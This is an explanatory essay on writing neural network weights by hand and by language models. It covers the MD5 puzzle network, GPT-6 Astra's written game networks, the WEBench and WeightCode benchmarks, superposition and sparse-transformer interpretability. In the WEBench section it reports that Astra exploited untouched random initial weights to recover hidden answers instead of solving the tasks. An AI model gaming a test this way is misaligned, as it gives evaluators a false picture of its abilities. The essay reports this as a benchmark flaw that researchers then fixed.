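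He made progress by considering instead what the puzzle's author would have wanted, which was probably a function that brute force could not reverse. That suggested a hash. The layer widths repeated 32 times, and ChatGPT told him that common hash functions work in repeated blocks. He fed in some text, computed several hashes of it separately, and found that the MD5 hash matched the values just before the final comparison.

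The network's behaviour matched MD5 on a few short inputs but not on longer ones. Once the text reached 32 characters, or 256 bits, the network stored its length incorrectly. A length of 384 bits should become the bytes 128, 1, 0, 0, but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. Long texts vastly outnumber short ones, so the network does not compute MD5 for almost all of its possible inputs. Jane Street did not know about the bug until Alex reported it.

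To find the cause, Alex had a language model write an ordinary MD5 program, recorded the values of each variable, and searched the network for neurons with the same values. Some groups of neurons matched a variable exactly. He could then trace where the network departed from the algorithm on inputs of 32 characters or more. He could get this evidence about the mechanism because he had the complete algorithm to compare against.

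The puzzle could be solved without any of this work, because the target hash is visible in the biases of the second-to-last layer and hints suggested that the answer was two lower-case English words. Alex found the answer, "bitter lesson", by hashing pairs of words from a long enough list. The phrase comes from Rich Sutton's 2019 essay, which argues that general methods with more computing power outperform methods that encode human knowledge. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* reaches the answer in about 1.2 seconds without examining the other 2,719 layers, but its list of guesses came from Sutton's essay and had the answer at the top.

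The 1.1-gigabyte file holds about 275 million numbers at four bytes each, which makes it more than twice the size of the language model into which Fittschen and colleagues wrote an induction circuit. Size alone doesn't prevent people from writing a network by hand, because a program can fill in the weights once somebody has an exact algorithm. MD5 is an easy case because it repeats a few simple operations many times, so its specification is tiny compared with the file. Nobody has an exact algorithm for writing poetry, and the designer of the 36-parameter adder remarks, "I can hand code this one but not the one for writing poetry."

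## Networks written by GPT-6 Astra and other language models

The people who built the small adders and the MD5 network started from an exact algorithm. On 2 November 2026, four MIT researchers reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a language model could devise the algorithm as well as write the weights (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026). They asked GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had released in September, to write networks that play simple video games. They call this "weight-space programming" and describe the results as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms".

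### A Breakout network in one reply

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Astra received the rules and source code of a miniature version on a 10 × 10 grid. It had to fill in the 20,486 weights of a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons in a single reply, without running code, training the network or watching it play. The network averaged 517 points over 1,000 games. A network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation), a standard algorithm that adjusts weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

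Only 815 of the written weights are non-zero, and the network uses only six of the 32 neurons in its first layer. Two of these neurons detect which way the ball is moving. The other four predict the column where it will land, allowing for bounces off the side walls, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network has no connection to the bricks, so it scores by returning the ball for as long as it can, without aiming at them.

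A simplified version shows how neurons can do this. The input marks the ball's current cell and its trail, the cell it occupied one step earlier. Suppose the ball is in column 5 and the trail is in column 4. A neuron that subtracts the trail's column number from the ball's outputs ReLU(5 − 4) = 1, so the ball is moving right. If the ball is three rows above the paddle and moves one column per row, it will land in column 8. A second-layer neuron that subtracts the paddle's column number from the landing column and multiplies the result by 500 outputs 1,000 if the paddle is in column 6 and 0 if it is already in column 8. In Astra's network, the weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, so its neurons act as on/off switches. The PPO network uses nearly all of its weights, and half of them are smaller than about 0.08.

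The gap between 517 and 25 says less about training than it seems to. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, four researchers at the Alan Turing Institute point out that a tuned version of PPO has averaged about 679 points on this game, though perhaps with a different setup and scoring. The trained networks also did better on the two other games that Takehi and colleagues tried:

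| Game | Written by Astra, MIT | Written by Astra, Turing average | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 457 | 25 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 | 55 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 | 89 |

For a harder game, Go on a 9 × 9 board, Astra could use Python and wrote a network with 1.5 million weights. The network follows rules that a human player would recognise, such as counting the empty points next to each group of stones and spotting groups that are one move from capture. Against a PPO network of the same size, it won between 26% and 43% of games when Astra could not run it before submitting it, and between 70% and 79% when Astra could run it up to 50 times and revise the weights.

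In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing every prompt, reply and network, which few reports on AI capabilities do. But Maier notes that they generated only one network for each game, so readers can't tell from the post how much the scores would vary.

### Ruling out recall

The Turing team began replicating the result the day after the post appeared. In three runs, Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The original result was therefore typical, though an occasional network is much worse.

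Breakout is famous enough that Astra might have memorised a network for it, so the Turing team created mirror-image and upside-down versions. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 on one of these and 0 on the other. The networks it wrote for the altered games averaged 515 on both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could do this too, and two of the three networks it wrote for the mirror-image game scored about 450. In five of nine runs, though, it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote no weights.

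A mirrored Breakout is still a lot like Breakout, but *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) used 20 privately written, unpublished games, so recall can't explain its results. The models received each game's source code but not the test levels. With a fixed architecture of 57,289 parameters, Astra's weights solved 40% of the test episodes at the first attempt and 56% after up to three rounds of feedback. Replaying the solution to the most similar known level solved 2.5%. When Astra could also design the architecture, it reached 90% with feedback.

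### Programs in the form of networks

Maier's main objection is that the written networks are not evidence that Astra understands weights produced by training. Astra designed a program and then compiled it into weights, which Maier calls a genuine ability. Maier also thought the lack of a comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code was an obvious omission.

The Turing team compared Astra's networks with its Python programs and found that the networks scored between half and two-thirds as much. Earlier models could write the programs but, unlike Astra, could not turn a strategy into effective weights. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 and a network that scored about 31, and GPT-5.6 Sol's program for Asterix scored 301 while its network scored about 15.

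Lehmann found the same order on the unpublished games. With feedback, the four strongest models' Python programs solved between 97% and 100% of the test episodes. Across nine models, a network written at the first attempt solved at least half of a game's episodes in 70 cases, and in all 70 the same model's program did too. This fits the idea that a model works out a program first and then encodes it, but, as Lehmann says, any harder output format could produce the same pattern.

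Decompiling the networks gives more direct evidence. The Turing team gave Astra's Breakout weights to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra, along with the game's rules and source code, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The team let the models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Opus took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested, and both averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, the same as the network. Both also matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the weights.

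Trained transformers were much harder to decompile, even small ones that Huang and colleagues had trained on simple tasks. How well Astra's network plays doesn't explain the difference, because the same two models also produced exact programs for a written network that scored 1 point, reproducing its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol decompiled Astra's Breakout network perfectly, although it could not write a strong one itself.

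In the networks that the strongest models designed for Lehmann's games, 93% of the parameters are exactly zero, and 90% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. The networks, which Lehmann calls "programs in network form", contain logic gates, such as 1 − min(ReLU(x), 1) for NOT and a product for AND.

Writing these programs as networks also brings little benefit. People usually want a program in this form so that training can improve it, but when Lehmann applied standard PPO to weights written for the fixed network, their success rate fell from 50% to 1%. Adding random noise one ten-millionth the size of a typical weight cut it from 51% to 31%, mostly by disturbing the exact zeros. The induction circuit that Fittschen and colleagues wrote was far more robust and remained a good starting point for training. They had matched it to measurements of a trained network, whereas Lehmann's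 language models worked only from a game's source code.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, was also unsurprised that the networks work. People had already shown on AdderBoard that a simple program can be turned into a network. Goedecke compares Astra's feat to writing machine code directly, which is impressive, but a compiler does the job better. When a Hacker News commenter complained that this undersold the result, Goedecke replied that the result was very impressive, but no more than one would expect of models that can solve famous problems in mathematics. That seems right about the written networks, though people don't normally write 20,000 weights in one go without testing any of them.

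### Handwritten digits

Playing Breakout takes only a few rules. To test Astra on a task without such rules, the Turing team asked it to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, again in one reply, without tools or access to the images.

| Classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | about 10% |
| Astra's written networks, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average training image of each digit | 82.0% |
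| Trained network of the same shape | 96.7% |

Each time, Astra built a first layer of coarse detectors for strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and a second layer that compared their outputs with several imagined ways of drawing each digit. The networks correctly identified between 74% and 86% of 0s and 1s, but only about 20% of 9s. Astra did equally well when the team asked for a network that reads digits turned sideways, so it was not recalling a known classifier here either.

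Classifying half the digits correctly is a respectable result for somebody who has to imagine the handwriting. But the average image of each digit contains information about how people really write, so a crude method that uses these averages does better than a clever method without that information, as Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compression predicts.

A later experiment gave a model some of that information. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to write a convolutional digit classifier with 5,994 weights. Claude could not fit or search for weights, but it had 50 attempts, and after each one it saw the loss, the accuracy and a table of which digits the network had confused. Its three final networks got 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% of the test images right.

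In the best run, the first network was a set of hand-drawn templates and scored 71%. Better detectors for corners and strokes raised accuracy to 83% by the 18th attempt. Claude also used 22 of its 50 attempts to measure the training images through the feedback, and rebuilding the classifier from those measurements raised accuracy to 89%. A good part of the improvement therefore came from data, though without an optimiser. Toumbourou compares the process to computer vision in the 1990s, when researchers designed features by hand and had to start again for each new problem.

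### Reading trained weights

Takehi and colleagues also tested whether Astra could explain trained networks, which is a different ability from writing one that plays Breakout. Astra was shown the raw weights of four trained game networks and, without tools, named all four games. It also named the shape that each of three small image-generating networks draws. Another network, which drove a simulated car, had failed all 256 attempts at a jump. Astra repaired it by changing 3.5% of its weights in one edit, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 tests.

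Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects to how the post presents these results. The post's summary says that Astra can tell what a network does "just by looking at the raw weights", then moves straight to Qwen, a language model that Astra improved at mathematics. But only the three experiments above worked from raw weights alone, on networks with at most 172,000 weights, and for every language model Astra wrote and ran Python. Honnibal argues that a single technique that could both write a small network from scratch and improve a large one would imply a deep ability, but that two unrelated techniques do not. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, also thinks the post should have kept the two topics apart, though neither objection casts doubt on the measurements.

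Goedecke objects that the games were easy to recognise. The input consists of separate grids with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and three lines of Python can add up the size of the weights leaving each cell and plot the result as a heatmap. In the Breakout network, the agent's weights form a horizontal line along the bottom, which is obviously a paddle. A Hacker News commenter disagreed that the pictures are so obvious, and Goedecke attributed this to the commenter not knowing which games researchers tend to use. The Turing team explains that the pictures appear because the weights from a cell's input stay small if an object never enters that cell during training, so the first layer records where objects were.

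The team then trained networks on games that Astra could not have seen in this form. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. In all three runs, Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but wrongly thought that the player collects a mole by stepping on it and should avoid the "do nothing" action. In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described the descent and the moving hazards, but never noticed that the ship fires them, and called the game Frogger. In one of three runs on a third game, Astra reasoned that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, since the player never leaves the middle row, and correctly concluded that they fire shots. It missed this in the other two runs.

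So Astra learned from the weights where things are, but much less about what the network does with them. Ahmed (2026) similarly concludes in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that reading weights without tools is better described as local arithmetic plus prior knowledge than as tracing the computation through the network.

With Python, Astra worked out more of the mechanism. In three small transformers trained on single characters, it found the heads that copy earlier text, with no false positives, by multiplying weight matrices together. Elhage and colleagues had published this method for the purpose, but the prompt did not mention it. Astra also had to name the language each transformer had been trained on. Maier considers the search for copying heads the strongest part of the experiment on these transformers because the post checks the answer against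 measurements of the heads. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, thought the whole post was best seen as Astra being "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research".

### WEBench and the limits of working from weights

The MIT experiments cover a handful of networks. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani built WEBench at Stanford, a benchmark of 210 tasks that involve constructing, repairing, merging or analysing small networks (*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and could run a network up to 50 times, but it could not train anything or fit weights to outputs. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 instances, or 83%.

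| What determines the right answer | Passed | Attempted |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 | 448 |
| The weights and a statistical assumption stated in the task | 256 | 271 |
| How the network behaves on real data that Astra does not see | 514 | 742 |

The total leaves out 149 failures on instances for which nobody has demonstrated a permitted solution. Counting them would lower the pass rate to 76%.

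In one of the tasks that can be solved only from the weights, Astra had to work out how many steps a network would take before its outputs repeated. The network has six counters that each restart after a fixed number of steps. Two counters with periods of 4 and 6 steps, for example, repeat together after 12 steps. With six counters, the answer can exceed 10 trillion steps, but a permitted run covers only 1,024. Astra read the periods from the weights, wrote the conditions for a repeat as equations in modular arithmetic, and solved them with the Chinese remainder theorem. It got all 20 instances right without running the network.

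All but two of the 243 failures involved trained weights, and 228 depended on unseen data. In a typical failure, Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a cat and dog breed classifier so that each new class combined two similar breeds. Suppose the row of weights for breed A is (1, 0), the row for breed B is (0, 1), and a photograph of breed A has the features (4, 0). The photograph scores 4 for breed A. Astra roughly averaged the two rows, which gives (0.5, 0.5) and lowers the score to 2, so an unrelated class that scores 3 wins. Taking the larger number in each position instead gives (1, 1) and keeps the score at 4.

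Astra submitted the averages for all ten networks without testing them, and all ten failed. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani added the hint that the features are never negative, Astra worked out by itself that it should take the larger numbers instead, and eight of the ten passed. It already had the mathematics it needed, but it had not checked what the trained network's features were like.

This weakness may not last. Astra had passed 13 of 30 instances from the tasks where it had done worst, and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 29. Where the answer depended on unseen photographs, the score rose from 1 to 14 out of 15. Some of the improvement is an artefact of choosing instances that the older model had failed, but it is too large for that to explain all of it.

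WEBench also shows that a model can find the right answer without understanding the network. In early versions of some tasks, training had left a few of a network's random starting weights untouched. Astra tried to use these to work out the state of the random number generator, so that it could regenerate the original weights and read off the hidden answer. It succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded those instances and rebuilt the tasks. On one rebuilt task, which involves naming a classifier's shuffled outputs, Astra's passes fell from four out of five to none.

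### Writing new abilities into trained networks

*WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests understanding of a trained network more directly, by having Claude Opus 5.5 add to what the network can do. Claude wrote programs that read the network's weights and compute changes to them without gradients. Claude could run the network and check up to eight candidate edits against labelled examples.

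One of the networks was a transformer that turns commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Its training data included "jump" only as a command on its own, and it got every longer command containing "jump" wrong. Claude's program moved the vector for "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added weights for the jumping action to the output layer. After these changes to 257 weights, the network got 99.8% of the new commands right and did as well as before on the old ones. Training the network on commands generated from the grammar instead raised its accuracy on the new commands to 99.6% and changed 152,718 weights.

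The edit works only if the rest of the transformer treats these verbs alike, so its success is evidence that the trained network does. It resembles a splice-in test with a very small written part. Claude could use the checks to discard edits that failed, which weakens the evidence a little, but eight checks are far too few to find 257 useful numbers by trial and error.

Li and colleagues also ran ten of Claude's programs, written for image classifiers, on five separately trained networks of the same design. On average, the programs achieved between 83% and 110% of their original gains. Copying the changed weights into the other networks gained almost nothing. The programs, which measure each network before editing it, therefore capture something the networks share that the copied weights do not.

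Results for large networks have so far been weaker. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, found that models can write working control policies from scratch but lack the precision to patch language models without causing damage elsewhere. A newer benchmark of 152 tasks, *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), focuses on small open language models. Its tasks include identifying the data used to fine-tune a model.

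### Who understands the network

Olah and colleagues proposed hand-writing a neural network's weights as a test of whether people understand the network, and it is not obvious what the test measures when a language model writes the weights.

In the Breakout experiment, Astra had no feedback and had to predict what every weight would do before anything ran. This matters because a model that can run its network repeatedly may find good weights by trial and error, without being able to say why they work. The altered games rule out recall, and the decompiled programs confirm that the network follows the plan Astra described. If a person had done all this, we would say that they understood the network they had written. Dretske's son assembled a television without learning how it works, but he had a manual. Astra had only the rules of a game and an empty network, and had to come up with the strategy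 too, which a compiler like Tracr never does. One can still doubt that a language model understands anything in the full sense, but would need a reason other than Astra's performance here.

Astra understood Breakout and the arithmetic of ReLU neurons, but it had not explained any trained network. Its weights prove the weakest of the three claims, that this architecture can play Breakout well, and don't support the other two. Astra's network scores 517 and the PPO network scores 25, so it fails as an explanation of the PPO network even if only their outputs are compared.

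Lehmann's games show that written and trained weights can behave very differently in the same architecture. Lehmann trained the fixed network to imitate a perfect player, and it solved 92% of episodes on the levels it had trained on. When Lehmann redrew those levels with different colours and shapes, the trained network solved 13%, while Astra's written weights lost about 1 percentage point. The reason is visible in the first layer, where most of the written neurons that respond to colour treat many colours the same way, while every trained one has a separate pattern for each of the 16 colours. The written weights are better because the language models could read the source code, which shows that colour doesn't matter. Anyone who used them to explain the trained network would wrongly predict that it also ignores colour.

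Language models could take the original test in a stricter form than people have managed. One model would study a trained network and explain it in words. A second model, which had never seen the network, would write new weights from the explanation alone, and researchers would compare the two networks' outputs and inner activations. Unlike the work on curve detectors, this would be a real clean room. Judging by the Turing results, an explanation of the Whac-A-Mole network written from its raw weights would leave out the whacking. The second model might know enough about Whac-A-Mole to fill that gap, which would make the explanation look more complete than it was, so the test would need networks that do something unfamiliar.

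Feynman's line is about what "I" cannot create, and a researcher who receives a file of weights from Astra did not create them. Nobody can explain in detail how Astra arrives at its answers, and OpenAI hides most of its reasoning, so in this respect the researcher is no better off than with an optimiser. But the file is far easier to understand than a trained network, and it comes with notes.

Before giving the weights, the language models describe what each hidden neuron is supposed to compute. Lehmann tested these descriptions on five strong networks written by the models, first recording what should happen if the components they named stopped working, then disabling those components. In one network, the model had described a group of channels as a flood fill, which can find a way through a maze by spreading a signal outwards from cell to cell. When Lehmann set those channels to zero, the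 network's success rate fell from 97% to zero. Of 17 such predictions, 14 were right, which is a good record, though the three misses are a reason to keep checking.

Someone who reads the notes and confirms them in this way understands the network roughly as a programmer understands a colleague's code. They could probably write a similar network, but they have not passed the test themselves until they do. They may also learn methods that work on trained networks. In one WEBench task, Astra had to adapt a classifier to photographs with missing colour values, without seeing any photographs. It noticed that one layer stores the variance of each of its 96 filters over the training images, and that each variance gives an equation for how the colours in those images vary together. Astra solved the 96 equations, used the result to estimate the missing values, and passed 49 of 50 instances. Anyone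 who follows its working can use the same method on another network of that kind.

The Turing team thinks written networks could also serve as test cases for interpretability tools. They could be more varied than Tracr's networks and perform more realistic tasks, with a description of every neuron to check a tool's findings against. At present, they would share the main weakness of Tracr's networks, being much easier to read than any trained network.

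## Whether the test extends to large language models

The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba, has 873 million, and nobody can write all of them from an explanation. But a researcher can write the weights of one part, such as an attention head or an MLP layer, and apply the splice-in test to it.

### Scoring a written part

The usual score is the fraction of performance recovered:

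(loss with the part removed − loss with the written part) / (loss with the part removed − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 3.00, rises to 3.20 when one part is removed, and falls to 3.05 when a hand-written version takes that part's place. The replacement recovers 0.15 of the 0.20 increase, so its score is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. A perfect replacement scores 1, and one that does no better than removing the part scores 0. Redwood Research's percentages for idealised attention patterns in induction heads were scores of this kind.

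The score depends heavily on how the part is removed. If a particularly destructive method raises the loss to 10, the same written part, with the same loss of 3.05, scores 6.95/7.00 = 0.993. Replacing the part's output with its average usually raises the loss less than replacing it with zeros, so the same written part usually scores lower.

Even a score of 0.99 can hide a large loss in performance, because the last small reductions in loss take the most computing to achieve. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated in 2020 that a language model's loss is inversely proportional to roughly the 0.05 power of the computing used to train it, so getting from 3.05 to 3.00 takes about 39% more computing. In 2024, OpenAI researchers passed GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. This recovered 98.2% of the loss, relative to replacing the activations with zeros,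 but the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*).

Errors can also accumulate. If a hundred written parts each added 0.05 to the loss and the errors simply summed, the loss would rise from 3 to 8. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so the fraction could still be close to 1 for a written head that works on ordinary prose but fails on chemical formulas. A convincing result would therefore report the fraction, how much lost training the rise in loss is equivalent to, and the kinds of text on which the written part does worst.

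### Superposition

To splice a hand-written part into a network, its author has to know which directions in the residual stream carry the features it needs. This is difficult in a trained language model because many features share the same entries, rather than each having its own as in Tracr's networks.

In a small hand-written example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is on, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which a ReLU turns into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are on, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are on, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works only when features are rarely on together.

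In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and others at Anthropic trained tiny networks to represent more sparse features than they had dimensions. Some networks arranged the features in this triangle, and others in opposite pairs or pentagons. The hand-set weights closely match the trained ones here, but these networks only store features and read them back.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), by Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, gives hand-set constructions that also compute. One takes the logical AND of every pair of features. Each neuron connects to randomly chosen features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it is positive only when at least two of its features are on. A later layer computes whether features i and j are both on by averaging the neurons that connect to both.

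Suppose there are 1,000 features, of which two are on, and 10,000 neurons, each connected to a tenth of the features. About 100 neurons connect to both features in any given pair, i and j. If i and j are on, all of these neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If i and some other feature k are on, only the neurons that also connect to k respond, so the average is about 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases, and the 10,000 neurons compute the ANDs of all 499,500 pairs. The construction proves that a network can compute far more logical operations than it has neurons. It also shows that looking at neurons individually can be unhelpful, since each one connects to an arbitrary sample of features.

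It is much less clear whether trained networks compute this way. One toy network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (Probably) Not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in its training targets. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. The constructions therefore support the weakest of the three claims, about what an architecture can compute, and so far provide little evidence about GPT-4 or Qwen.

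Superposition is less of an obstacle inside a hand-written part than at its inputs and outputs. Whoever writes the weights can give each feature its own neuron and use as many neurons as necessary, because the splice-in test compares only input-output behavior. But the part still has to take inputs in which features are superposed and produce outputs that the trained layers after it can use.

### Small weights and stored facts

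Explanations of a network usually cover only its large weights. Suppose a neuron has one weight of 1 and 10,000 weights of 0.01 with random signs, and all its inputs are 1. Together, the small weights typically contribute about 1 in magnitude, as much as the large one. Each small weight has little effect alone, so an author who checks them one at a time might leave them all out.

Effects can also combine in ways that individual tests miss. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained a change to 1,398 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B that makes the model more likely to finish its reasoning on maths problems. The unedited model finished one or two of 500 answers. Syed split the change into two groups of weights, and the model finished about 60 to 65 answers with either group alone and about 340 with both.

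The test is also hard to extend to language models because much of what they do depends on facts that no short rule generates. A Python programmer knows that "import numpy as" continues with "np" only because other programmers write it that way. Astra's digit classifier also lacked this kind of information about the world.

In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim describes a program written by a language model. The program uses counting, with no optimiser, to compile statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text into almost 8 GiB of tables. These tables make up over 97% of the finished model's stored bytes, and training sets the weights of a 103-million-parameter network that reads them. The combined model reached a perplexity of 46.4, compared with 52.1 for a model with the same number of parameters and no tables. Kim estimates that making the network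 about 1.5 times larger would give a similar improvement.

A program can fill in 97% of a language model's stored weights, but that figure greatly overstates how much those weights contribute to its predictions. The model without tables is not much less accurate, and nobody hand-wrote the network that does most of the predicting. The short program is also not a short description of the model's knowledge, since the facts come from the text it counts.

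### Backup parts

A trained network can do the same job in several places. In 2022, Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads in GPT-2 that copy a person's name into the answer, and other heads took over much of the copying. Such backups can also compensate for a faulty hand-written part, which inflates the recovery score.

| Loss | Backup working | Backup disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Original part | 3.00 | 3.00 |
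| Written part | 3.01 | 3.12 |
| Part removed | 3.05 | 3.20 |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.40 |

In this invented example, the hand-written part does less than half of what the original did, but it scores 0.80 because the backup makes up the difference. Disabling the backup reveals the problem, but only if the researcher knows where the backup is. A large model may have many backups, and some may respond only to particular failures.

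### Transformers with few connections

One way around these obstacles is to train a language model that is easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

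They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

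The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a neuron or a channel that a layer reads or writes, and an edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer look at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so it finds the opening mark, and the second's as its value, so it copies which kind it was.

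This circuit is simple enough for a person to write from scratch. Gao and colleagues did not do this, and their circuit fails the clean-room test because it keeps its trained weights. But setting nine connections by hand would not take long, and the person would have a good chance of getting the details right because the paper shows all of them.

Gao and colleagues' circuit for nested lists predicts that the model will make mistakes on long lists. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close only one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did fail on long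 lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Random testing might have taken much longer to find that failure.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. The circuits also get messier on harder tasks. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

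*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers, but not in dense ones. Sparse models are therefore promising candidates for hand-writing, but success with them would not automatically carry over to the dense models people use.

### Trained replacements

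Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The same approach worked less well on a second task.

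Other researchers replace a dense model's MLP layers with transcoders, which are wider layers trained to produce the same outputs using only a few features at a time. Anthropic has used transcoders to trace circuits in its production models. Gao and colleagues point out that this method does not fully explain attention patterns, and that the connections between features are so noisy that researchers have to trace them separately for each prompt.

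Both methods replace part of a trained network with something more readable and measure how well the network then works. This resembles the splice-in test, but an optimiser found the replacement's weights, so a good score doesn't show that anybody understood the original. The replacement may also get the same outputs by different steps. To turn this into a hand-writing test, somebody would have to explain the replacement and then write its weights by hand.

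### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the original weights and divides each matrix into simple pieces that add up to it. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two pieces:

- a piece with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), which responds only to the sum of the two inputs
- a piece with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which responds only to their difference

Each piece is rank-1, meaning it reads along one direction and writes along one direction. On the input (1, 1), the second piece outputs zero, so deleting it changes nothing. On (1, −1), the same is true of the first piece. Both inputs involve all four weights of the original matrix, but each involves only one of the pieces.

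A matrix can be split up in countless ways, so the method adds further requirements. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) summarises them: each piece should be as simple as possible, each input should need as few pieces as possible, and deleting any combination of the pieces an input doesn't need should leave the output unchanged. An adversarial version of training looks for the most damaging combination to delete, which makes it harder for a piece to look unnecessary when it isn't.

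*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applied this method to a complete four-layer language model with 28 million parameters, not counting its token vectors, and produced 9,972 pieces. Many of the attention pieces span several heads, which makes it harder to rewrite the model one head at a time. Two decompositions of the model from different random starts agreed only partly. Their best-matching pieces had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction.

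Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computing needed by decomposing only what the model uses for chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one unexplained remainder. They extracted 1,638 pieces that handle CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computing used for the full decomposition. When they deleted everything else, the model still predicted CSS fairly well but became useless at predicting English and Python.

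Vigouroux and Sharkey then studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters on just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". These two prompts involved 248 pieces of the model, some of which have general functions, such as marking the start of a line. They chose two pairs of pieces that were specific to one prompt or the other, then swapped and rescaled their output directions without changing their input directions. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". It behaved almost exactly as before on most other text, including other places where "np" or "pd" was the right answer.

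This edit is good evidence about the mechanism because the researchers predicted a specific, odd result that their training method was not designed to produce. It still falls short of hand-writing, since the pieces come from the trained weights. As Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge, the method may also miss redundant mechanisms, because a few of the relevant pieces can be enough to reproduce the output.

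### The edit to Qwen

The best-known attempt to rewrite part of a language model also provides the least evidence about hand-writing weights. Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often gets stuck repeating itself. With the settings Takehi and colleagues used, 93% of its MATH-500 answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra could use Python, practice problems and up to 50 batches of model runs. ZhiW (2026) reports in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem but not how to fix it.

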